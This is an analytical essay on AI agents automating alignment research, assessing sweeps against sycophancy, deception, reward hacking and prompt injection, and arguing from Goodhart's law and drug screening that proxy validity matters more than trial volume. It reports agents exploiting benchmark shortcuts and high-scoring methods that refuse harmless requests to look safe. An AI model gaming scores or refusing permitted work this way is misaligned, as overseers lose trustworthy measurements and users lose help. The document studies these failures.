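The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a held-out test for every failure. But trying more methods did not reliably bring more progress. The agents closed 96% of the headroom on reward hacking with 44 methods, but only about a quarter of it on sycophancy with 221. Other searches against sycophancy, with the same tests and model, closed 23% and 29%. The agents seem to reach a plateau on that problem, and running more of them for longer might not help much.

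The capability check was also weaker than it sounds, because it could detect only large losses. On 200 questions, a score of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. A model that fell from 70% to 58% would still pass, because the two intervals would overlap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method could fail only if it lowered the model's score by roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The mathematics score also fell by 10 points in the work on reward hacking, where the agents did best.

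None of these drops is statistically significant on its own, but all ten scores fell, which would happen about one time in a thousand if each score had been as likely to rise as to fall. A company might accept a model that follows instructions less well in exchange for a large cut in deception, but the sweep did not account for this trade-off because it did not penalize losses below the threshold.

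### The 28 researchers

To find out how people would do on the same tests, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify the training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. A second expert then reviewed each plan. Chen and colleagues implemented every accepted idea and trained the target model on it three times.

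The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours from the team's first idea (95% interval: 1.9 to 10.9 hours). Five agents worked at once, so this was up to 32 agent-hours, or about $130 in model calls, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

On three of the seven failures, the agents had no valid human score above zero to beat. Every human idea against reward hacking and social bias scored zero, so the agents only needed a valid method that scored above zero, and on reward hacking they had one at the start. The best human idea against power seeking failed the capability check, but the researchers still used its safety score for the comparison. On the other four failures, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the human score, from 2.8 hours for prompt injection to 14.5 for jailbreaks.

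The researchers' zeros were largely due to the rules. None of them could run their ideas and revise them, while an agent saw its score on each test after every attempt. An idea that worked well on two tests and slightly missed on the third got zero, and the researcher had no chance to find out and fix it. The researcher who wrote the plan for reducing deception foresaw this problem, warned that too small a change to the model would score zero just like a broken model, and included instructions to train harder if that happened.

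Chen and colleagues publish that plan, the best human idea against deception, beside the agents' winning method, and the two are very similar. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it would if asked plainly, and both use the model's own honest answers as training examples. The researcher's plan concentrated on prompts where the model had given in to the pressure. The agents' method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that the user added a true statement to one and a false statement to the other. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by always contradicting the user.

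Anthropic reports that on deception the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. It also reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the 85% is the average of the best methods from several searches, each chosen from a large number of attempts, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The comparison between the best methods is therefore more informative. A researcher who never ran an experiment had the central idea, and that proposal achieved most of what the agents' best method did. The agents needed 9.7 hours of trial and error to beat it. On deception, at least, their lead seems to come more from testing and refinement than from a better initial idea.

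This supports part of the brute-force claim. If a person and a sweep arrive at the same idea, and the sweep also works out the details, there is little reason to have the person spend eight hours on it. That fits the finding that human starting ideas did not help, which came from comparing 30 searches that had such an idea with 30 that did not. But the result doesn't show what an experienced researcher could do with the same chance to experiment as the agents. In the April study, people could revise their work, but only two took part and they had far less time than the agents. The August study had many more people, but none of them could revise anything.

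Chen and colleagues don't treat their result as a direct comparison either. They note that the agents' winning score is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards, and that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time, resources and incentive, might have produced stronger ideas. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is worded more carefully. In its abstract, they describe the human methods as "one-shot" and say that the agents' methods "largely" preserve capability. The original abstract did not include "largely".

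### A search on a production model

The ten searches used five small target models, with about two to seven billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and found that the agents could reduce all ten failures together. In their most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, to see whether one generation of AI could help align a stronger successor. That version had received some initial training on alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

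The score this time came from Petri, an auditing tool. One model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and talks to the target, and a judge model rates the worst thing the target does. Training that fixes one failure can make another worse, so Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten failures at once. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them, made the target refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was in a test.

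Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning method used about 2,400 training examples built from simple templates and public data sets. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

That efficiency figure compares two different jobs. Sonnet 5 had to improve ten behaviours, while Anthropic's production training has to prepare a model for far more. The researchers also chose Sonnet 5's best attempt using the same audit that produced the 65%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a model at this stage might still need. The result is still impressive, because a weaker model brought an early version of a commercial model to within seven points of the released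 version in two and a half days.

### What people had decided beforehand

In both studies, people had settled a great deal before the agents began to search.

| Decision | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Train a strong model using only a weak model's labels | Reduce ten failures, each narrowed to one behaviour |
| Score | PGR, calculated from correct labels that the agents could not see | Geometric mean of the headroom closed, with a pass-or-fail capability check |
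| Models | A pair with a large gap in ability, a teacher better than chance, and a student small enough to train in under two hours | For each failure, the model with the most room to improve, out of those scoring between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety test |
| Data | Chat preferences for the search, with mathematics and coding kept back for later tests | Three to five public tests for each failure, with another held out |
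| Rules | No correct labels, unlimited submissions, no set workflow | Half an hour of training per method, no test data, no examples from stronger models |

Chen and colleagues originally wrote that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The other version of their paper refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible humans had specified them. For every candidate test, the researchers read roughly 25 questions and 25 of a model's responses. They checked that the answer key was right, that the test differed from the others for the same failure, and that a bad response showed the failure rather than just confusion about the task. With at least three tests and one held-out test for each of ten failures, they would have read about 2,000 items, assuming a separate sample for each test and not counting any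 rejected candidates.

The researchers in April also tried to close off shortcuts. For example, they balanced the correct and incorrect coding solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess the label from how hard the problem looked. The agents still found ways to do well on mathematics and coding without learning from the weak teacher, which is why the researchers used only chat preferences for the main search. The trials helped them frame the problem, because they had not predicted any of these tricks, but people still had to recognise that a high score obtained this way did not answer their question.

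Some decisions depended on a theory of the failure. Chen and colleagues hold that lying under pressure and lying on instruction arise through different mechanisms, and that a fix for one may not work on the other. They chose to study lying under pressure and picked a held-out test of the same kind. The 82% for deception therefore measures progress only on that kind of lying, and the agents had no reason to look for a method that would also stop a model from lying on instruction.

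## Which ideas a search can reach

The sweep formula assumed random draws, with every option in the search space equally likely. AI agents instead try the ideas they are inclined to propose, and copies of the same model tend to have the same inclinations, so a hundred extra trials may all test variations on one idea.

Suppose that only one family of methods contains anything that works, and that one in 50 methods in that family succeeds. If the agents devote a tenth of their trials to that family, they will need 500 trials on average to find a success. If they devote one trial in a thousand to it, they will need 50,000. At $10 a trial, the search would cost $5,000 in the first case and $500,000 in the second. The cost therefore depends on the share of successes among the ideas the agents propose, which may be far above or below the share among all possible ideas. An inclination toward promising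 methods saves trials, as a researcher's taste does, but a poor inclination can add so many trials that cheap experiments are no longer an advantage.

### Measuring how crowded a search is

A common measure of variety is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory. Researchers sort the agents' ideas into families, work out the share pᵢ that falls into each, and compute

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

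The entropy H, measured in bits, is zero when every idea belongs to one family and highest when the ideas are spread evenly across families. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally popular families that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to picture than bits.

Wen and colleagues had Claude sort their agents' ideas into eleven families, including self-training (the student learns from its own predictions), data filtering and ensembles (several models vote). If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, the most that nine agents can reach. If seven of them choose self-training, one filters data and one builds an ensemble, it is

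(7/9) log₂(9/7) + 2 × (1/9) log₂ 9 ≈ 0.28 + 0.70 ≈ 0.99 bits.

Two to the power 0.99 is about 2, so the nine agents provide only as much variety as an even split between two families.

Agents that have learned which family of methods works should concentrate on it, so low entropy isn't always a bad sign. The measure can't distinguish this learning from habit. It also depends on how the methods are labeled, since two methods in the same family may differ in ways that matter.

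### Vague directions in the April study

In the April search, each of the nine agents started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Wen and colleagues compared them with a second team of nine agents that chose their own directions and quickly converged on a few types of method, such as self-training. The directed team's ideas stayed more varied, and it improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

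Anthropic reports that the undirected agents nearly tripled the human researchers' score, which would put their PGR a little below 0.7, compared with 0.97 for the directed team. On this problem, agents could make most of the progress without advice on where to look, but a few words of advice seem to have helped considerably.

More detailed guidance hurt the development runs, whether it was a fixed workflow or a list of ideas that Claude had written in advance. Like the undirected team, the list had too many ideas in areas like self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate made it somewhat more varied but didn't solve the problem. The model still favored the same kinds of ideas when it thought longer before the experiments, and vague directions from the researchers worked better.

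A little framing helped, but a lot of it hurt. The evidence that a little helped comes from only one team of each kind. Because the nine agents in a team read one another's posts, their results are not independent, and each team should be counted as closer to one result than to nine.

### Human ideas in the August study

Chen and colleagues tested starting points more thoroughly. They compared 30 searches that started with a human idea against 30 that didn't, and found no benefit from starting with one. Agents given a researcher's plan had to implement it faithfully and then improve it. They could abandon the plan if they had given it a fair try and another method clearly did better.

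Giving all the agents the same idea might have narrowed the search, so Chen and colleagues also tried giving each agent a different one. They ran three kinds of team against jailbreaks, seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams of five agents sharing one idea, and teams of five with an idea each. All three performed about equally well. The five different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, or roughly 3.7 equally popular families instead of 2.8. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families.

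The agents also proposed similar methods in most of the other searches. In seven of the ten, a single training method accounted for at least 88% of the proposals, and it was usually the one that dominated published research on that failure. For power seeking, 95% of the proposals trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For sycophancy, 98% trained it on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. Only about four of the roughly 220 sycophancy proposals tried anything else. If some other approach worked once in every 50 attempts, four attempts would have had an 8% chance of revealing it, compared with 45% for 30 attempts.

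The agents mostly kept to the same methods, but on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty they switched to a different training method about halfway through, once that method began to score better.

It is hard to tell how much the crowding hurt the searches. Across the ten searches, variety stayed roughly level or fell slightly while scores kept rising, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between variety and score. A typical search reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run, which they read as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But any search with diminishing returns would show the same pattern, and average variety barely changed between the early and late phases, so the change in variety can't explain much of the slowdown.

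As a more direct test, Chen and colleagues ran two further searches that forced the agents away from familiar ideas. Agents could train a model only if a judge, another copy of Claude with web access, rated the idea as sufficiently surprising given the existing literature. Against sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the headroom, up from 23% without the filter. Against power seeking, the best method closed 41% with or without the filter. A separate behavioural audit reversed the ranking. In that audit, the surprising method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. Because there was only one filtered search for each failure, this is weak evidence that better ideas existed beyond those the agents usually propose. It does show that agents can produce unusual ideas when required to, so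 their usual proposals reflect preference more than ability.

### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies tested different kinds of guidance. An agent given a vague direction can explore a region of the search space to find what works, while an agent given a complete plan starts at a single point. Chen and colleagues did not test vague directions. Both studies tested detailed ideas and neither found a benefit, even though the ideas came from Claude in the April study and from experienced people in the August one.

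The August agents also had more to start with, because even the teams without a human plan had the literature survey. Chen and colleagues point out that the published methods in the survey are human ideas too, so their comparison tests only whether a person or the agent should choose among directions, not whether human ideas help. The April agents had no such survey, so vague directions may have given them some of the variety that the later teams got from reading.

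The problems differed as well. Sycophancy and jailbreaks have a large literature with methods that work reasonably well, and a team loses little if its members all settle on a good one. The methods that the April researchers took from earlier papers recovered less than a quarter of the performance gap, so agents had more to gain by trying different approaches.

The April difference may instead have been luck. Chen and colleagues' results varied considerably when they repeated a search under the same conditions. Repeating the April comparison with seven teams of each kind would settle the question, but it would cost roughly $250,000, at about $18,000 a team. Until someone does this, the August finding that detailed human plans don't help is better supported than the April finding that vague directions do, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

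### When a broad search is worth it

A search can also fail because of how it chooses its next trial. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, such as protecting private training data and making a model forget something it has learned. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each had 100 trials per run, so they differed mainly in how they decided what to try.

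The simplest agent was a hill-climber, which keeps a change if it improves the score and otherwise undoes it. The most elaborate used tree search, which stores many earlier versions, returns to the promising ones and keeps a journal of what it has learned. The hill-climber improved on the starting code by 0.192 on average and the tree search by 0.193, where 1 is the distance between the worst and best possible scores. Another tree-search agent came last of the six, although it had the strongest theoretical justification.

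Zou and colleagues then looked for features of a run that correlated with improvement. The variety of solutions an agent tried had almost no correlation (0.01), and neither did the amount of text the language model processed (−0.005). Agents did slightly better if they moved far from the starting code (0.12) and kept to a few directions of change. This is some evidence against variety for its own sake. But every run had the same 100 trials, so the result doesn't show whether more trials would help. The correlations also combine tasks on which agents typically improved by 0.01 with one on which they improved by about 0.9, and that difference could hide an effect of variety within each task.

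The two leading agents nearly tied overall, but their results on individual tasks also differed widely. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, the tree search improved the score by 0.113 and the hill-climber by only 0.003, while on one of the privacy tasks the hill-climber scored 0.575 and the tree search 0.482. Zou and colleagues suggest that hill-climbing works best when small changes often help, and a broader search when most changes fail and progress needs a different approach. When they divided the tasks this way, the hill-climber came first of seven agents on tasks with frequent improvements and sixth on the rest. To test the idea, they had included a hybrid agent that climbs until it stops improving and then branches out. It had the best average, 0.208, and was among the top two on both kinds of task. They divided the tasks after seeing the results, so the explanation needs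 a new test, but it would explain why the August agents could crowd together and still make progress.

### Ideas that models have not read about

Agents that converge on the published literature may have trouble finding anything outside it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this by asking models to match a discovery made after their training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

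The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a language model learns to write code by trial and error, the usual methods give it a single number for each attempt, so it learns very little about which part went wrong. But a failed program often produces an error message that explains the problem. SDPO turns these messages into detailed feedback on the whole attempt, with the model acting as its own teacher.

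Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access, and asked them to invent something better. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% at equal training time, because it slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique made almost no difference.

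Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. None of them matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper to read. So an agent can propose a good idea without the search ever showing that it works. A sweep that tests each idea once, with a flawed implementation, will discard good ideas as well as bad ones.

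The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, and nobody knows how many human attempts at the same problem failed first. The research community as a whole carries out a large search, and most individual researchers with the same budget would probably not have invented SDPO either. A much larger sweep might have found it. But the test is evidence against the hope that a few thousand dollars of experiments will lead an agent to any idea a talented researcher would have had.

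Fable 5 did far better in a contest where many small improvements add up. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, in which competitors train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 in almost nine days without internet access, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second at 2,920.

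None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents combined better learning-rate schedules, limits on the size of updates, averaging of weights near the end of training, and other techniques that resemble published ones. The starting recipe already contained a deeper human idea, the Muon optimizer, which adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole rather than entry by entry. The 82% therefore measures how well an agent can refine a recipe built around Muon. Prime Intellect did not test whether an agent could have invented Muon, and today's models have probably all been trained on text about it.

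Almost every model came up with the same winning ideas, yet their results differed widely. Prime Intellect attributes this to how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole family of ideas after one unlucky run, or treated failures caused by their own bugs as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to old failures when the rest of the recipe changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together.

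Fable 5 and Opus 5 kept their lead when Prime Intellect compared the models at an equal number of experiments. This counts against the claim that volume can replace judgement, because the weaker models had the right ideas and enough trials to test them but drew the wrong conclusions. It counts less against the narrower claim that volume can replace a feel for which ideas are promising, since nearly every model proposed the winning ones.

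### Who designs the search space

Research on automating neural network design shows how much a search's results depend on the people who decide what it can contain. Researchers had developed increasingly elaborate search methods, some of which trained one network to propose designs for another. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared these methods with random search in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), using two standard benchmarks, one for image recognition and one for text prediction. Random search that stopped unpromising trials early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method of the time. A version of random search that shared weights between candidate networks achieved the best result of any architecture search to date on the text benchmark.

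Brute force beat clever search algorithms here, but the random draws came from a space that people had designed with great care. The search chose only how to wire a small module, using a short list of operations that researchers already knew to be useful. A fixed template then assembled the module into a full network. In a space like that, a random design is often good. If the researchers had sampled arbitrary programs instead, almost none would have been a working network.

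Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on sycophancy. In three extra searches, they limited their agents to supervised fine-tuning, the standard way of training a model on example answers, and varied what else they allowed.

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data, including data they generated | 4.5% |
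| The same, with a frozen copy of the model as an additional teacher | 18.7% |
| Any training method | 26.4% |

Giving the agents freedom over the data did not improve the score, but allowing one extra training technique quadrupled it. Each figure comes from a single search, but the gap between 4.5% and 18.7% is larger than the differences Chen and colleagues saw elsewhere between sycophancy searches with the full range of methods. The gap also suggests that the agents had a good reason to concentrate on self-distillation when it was allowed.

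The agents that could choose their data freely but had no extra teacher proposed the most methods and finished last. If the researchers had started from the reasonable belief that sycophancy comes from bad training data, they would have set up this search. It would have produced a best method, a rising curve and a final score of 4.5%, and they could easily have concluded that sycophancy in small models is very hard to fix.

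## How closely the score must match the question

A sweep always produces a winner, even if its score has little to do with what the researchers want to know. Chen and colleagues' agents competed on a few hundred test questions about caving to users, but what matters is how a model treats people in real conversations. A score's validity is its correlation, ρ, with the thing it stands for, and runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

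### What the best of many trials is worth

Suppose that a sweep tries N methods and keeps the one with the highest score. Measure the score and the true value in standard deviations from their averages, so that an average method has 0 on both, and assume that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A method's true value then has one part that the score predicts and another that it misses:

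true value = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × e,

where e is a standard normal variable unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score does nothing to select for e, which is zero on average for the winner, as it is for every other method. The winner's expected true value is therefore

ρ × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum rises slowly, from about 2.51 for 100 draws to 3.85 for 10,000.

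| Trials | Expected top score | True value if ρ = 0.3 | True value if ρ = 0.6 | True value if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 3.47 |

With a validity of 0.60, the best of 100 trials has an expected true value of 1.50. The best of 10,000 trials has the same expected value if validity is 0.39, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.39 cancels a hundredfold increase in trials. Such a fall is realistic, because the usual ways to run more trials are smaller models, shorter training and quicker tests, and each of these can make the score a worse match for the question. The best of ten trials with a validity of 0.9 even has a higher expected true value than the best of 100,000 with a validity of 0.3.

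The formula also implies that extra trials never hurt as long as validity stays the same, and that even a poor score is much better than none. With a validity of 0.3, the highest-scoring of 10,000 methods should still be better than almost nine in ten of them.

The winner's score exaggerates how good it is, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for a score that equals the true value plus independent error. The share of a method's lead over the average that is real is

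Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)),

which equals ρ². If ρ is 0.6, a method that scores 25 points above average is on average only 9 points better. Some of the error is luck, which repeated measurement would reduce. The rest is a mismatch between the test and the question, and it stays the same however often anyone repeats the test.

The derivation treats trials as independent draws, but agents build on one another's methods. This dependence mostly affects how high the top score gets, and the discount for validity still applies. The riskier assumption is that the relationship between score and true value is the same for the highest scores as for ordinary ones.

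### When selection breaks the score

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen. Regressional Goodhart is the discount already derived. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. Extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee, because strong selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate, and adversarial Goodhart happens when someone has a reason to fake the measure.

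The harm from the extremal kind depends on how often the score is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the score as the true value plus an error and study the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that a huge score nearly always belongs to a good option, and this correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets harder. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values have, most huge scores come from huge errors. The correlation can then turn negative, so that selecting harder makes the result worse.

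El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a search can safely be when errors are thick-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9 across all options, keeping less than about the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A sweep that keeps the best of 150 methods is more selective still, since it keeps only the top 0.7%.

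*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a simulation that picked the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 options. The options' true value varied twice as much as the error in the score, which would ordinarily make the score a good one. The winner's true value kept rising with the number of options when the errors were normally distributed, but never rose significantly above the average when they came from the Lévy distribution, which has an extremely thick tail.

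Results this bad occur only when the tails are very heavy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that picking the best of n options avoids the most severe collapse for a broad class of rewards, including some with heavier tails than the normal distribution, but not power laws. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the correlation between score and true value can vanish among the top options while their true value keeps rising. In that case the score can no longer rank the top options, but the search that found them was still worthwhile.

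Most alignment tests cap scores at 100%, which limits how large their errors can be. But a few methods may reach a top score in a way that has nothing to do with the goal. For example, a model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak. If one method in a thousand works like this, a sweep of 100 methods has about a 10% chance of including one, while a sweep of 10,000 will almost certainly include several, and they will rank first. Because these methods are so rare, they would barely change the correlation between the score and the goal across the whole sweep, so a researcher who had measured that correlation in advance would have had no warning.

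Something close to this happened when Chen and colleagues ran week-long searches on two larger models. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48, while the best one that passed all the checks got 22. Every submission that scored above 22 refused too many harmless requests. On the 72-billion-parameter model, 12 rejected submissions outscored the winner. All 12 refused too much, and the four highest had also lost some of their ability to do school mathematics. Without these checks, both searches would have returned an overcautious model. The researchers had added the refusal check in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe.

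One remedy is to search less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result it calls Goldilocks' law, which says that however little information a proxy can carry about the true goal, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent pursuing it is limited enough. A sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. The 2022 scaling study found a milder version in experiments. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the true reward first rose and then fell, which ordinary independent error cannot explain.

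*Whether or Where?* (2026) sets a limit on how many candidates a search should choose from. It derives the limit by comparing scores with true outcomes within a fixed pool of candidates, then tests it on held-out data. But this method requires examples whose true value is already known, which researchers lack when they rely on a proxy.

### Cheaper drug screening and fewer drugs per dollar

Drug companies ran large sweeps long before alignment researchers did. A company may test a library of molecules against a protein involved in a disease, try the most promising ones in animals, and then test a few in patients, with each stage serving as a proxy for the next.

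The early stages of drug discovery became much more efficient. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that new techniques let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s as at the start of the 1980s. Automated screening then cut the cost of testing a library against a protein about tenfold, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. Yet the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. This trend is called Eroom's law, which reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, about the rapid improvement of computer chips. Over those sixty years, the cost of a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold.

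Scannell and Bosley ask whether a fall in validity could outweigh gains this large. In their model, each molecule has a score from a screening test and a true value, such as its effect in patients, and the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The company takes forward only molecules that score above a threshold. A higher threshold requires more screening. For example, a company that accepts one molecule in a thousand must test a thousand to find it. The outcome is the share of accepted molecules that would succeed. They tried one version in which 1% of candidates are good enough and another in which only one in 100,000 is.

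Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation ρ by 0.1 improved the results more than screening ten times as many molecules. In some cases, a change of 0.1 could offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss such a change in correlation as experimental noise but consider a tenfold gain in throughput large.

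Under the same assumptions, suppose that 1% of molecules are real successes and that the best molecule in a screen of 10,000 scores 3.85 standard deviations above average. If the test's validity is 0.4, that molecule has about a 20% chance of being a success. Screening a million molecules would raise the best score to about 4.86 and the chance to 34%. Screening only 10,000 with a validity of 0.5 would give a 32% chance.

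Throughput and validity also affect each other's value. Scannell and Bosley find that more screening helps a great deal when validity is high, but that even several orders of magnitude more does almost nothing when validity is very low. They advise making the test valid before making it fast.

Scannell and Bosley explain Eroom's law by arguing that good tests fall out of use once they succeed. A laboratory test or animal model that predicts human results well leads to effective drugs, and companies then move on to other diseases. The remaining diseases lack good tests, so researchers keep using bad ones. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies were too enthusiastic about testing isolated molecular targets, partly because managers can count the molecules screened much more easily than they can estimate how valid a test is. In the mid-twentieth century, by contrast, researchers often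 tried compounds directly in patients. They tested few compounds and often designed their trials badly, but what they observed was close to what they wanted to know.

There are other explanations for the decline:

- **Easy discoveries.** Earlier researchers may have found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this underrates how hard those discoveries were. It can also become circular, if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that finding them costs more.
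- **A higher bar.** A new drug has to compete with good existing ones, which Scannell and Bosley call the "better than the Beatles" problem. Stricter regulation raises the bar too. In their model, either change makes successes rarer and an unchanged test seem worse.
- **Unreliable research.** *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes how one group could reproduce the main findings of only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. In another analysis, more than two-thirds of 57 drug projects ended because of major discrepancies with published data.

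The unreliable findings may be partly a validity problem. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies translated into randomised human trials. But a result that nobody can reproduce in the same kind of mouse has failed regardless of how relevant mice are to people.

The model shows that a modest fall in validity could have cancelled the gains from cheaper screening, but not that it did. Nobody measured the average validity of drug tests across those sixty years, and Scannell and Bosley present the fall as a hypothesis. New drug approvals picked up from about 2012, and they attribute this to better tests for some cancers and rare diseases. The rise fits their explanation but doesn't rule out the others. Drug discovery is good evidence that a search can become much cheaper without producing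 more of what people want, but weaker evidence that a fall in validity is the reason.

Alignment researchers have one advantage over drug companies, in that they can run a new method on another benchmark or model within hours. A drug company may wait years to learn whether its screening tests predicted anything.

### How the April methods transferred

Wen and colleagues made this kind of check on their weak-to-strong search, in which the agents had worked only with judgements of chatbot replies. They applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student must judge whether a solution is correct. They let themselves adjust each method's settings but not add or remove any part of it.

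The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. Even 0.47 was about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved, so the agents had found something more general than a trick for chat data. But it was less than half the original score of 0.97.

The second method failed because it relies heavily on the answers the student gives before any training, and these were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. A search on chat data alone could not have penalised the method for this reliance.

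Wen and colleagues tested their chosen method on Claude Sonnet 4, using production data on which replies people find helpful. The method asks the strong model, in several wordings, which of two replies is better, and uses the answers to estimate how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong. It then corrects the labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. On this data, the model's own preferences were too weak a signal to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, by making the model choose between A and B without room to reason.

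Anthropic's news post calls the method in the failed production trial the agents' most effective, but according to the technical post, it reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original search, well below the best method's 0.97. The researchers did not test the 0.97 method in production, so the failed trial is no evidence of how it would do there.

These results show that validity depends on the question as well as the score. The chat score closely matched the question of what works on chat data with this particular teacher and student, but it was a looser match for what the researchers ultimately wanted to know, which was how to supervise a strong model with a weak one. Two methods and two new subjects are too few to estimate ρ reliably. The better method on chat was also better on both new subjects, so the score still had some value for ranking methods even where it predicted their performance poorly.

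### One benchmark or several

In the August study, Chen and colleagues tested whether the number of benchmarks matters by running a search against prompt injection with a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, instead of the three to five used in their main searches. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two tests from Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that players invented in an online game, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. The negative figure means that the model became easier to attack.

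However, the method closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, another test that the agents had not used, in which the hidden instructions reach an AI agent through its tools. InjecAgent was the main study's held-out test for prompt injection. If the researchers had relied on it alone, they would have concluded that the method generalised well. A single held-out test can share the weaknesses of the test that the search used.

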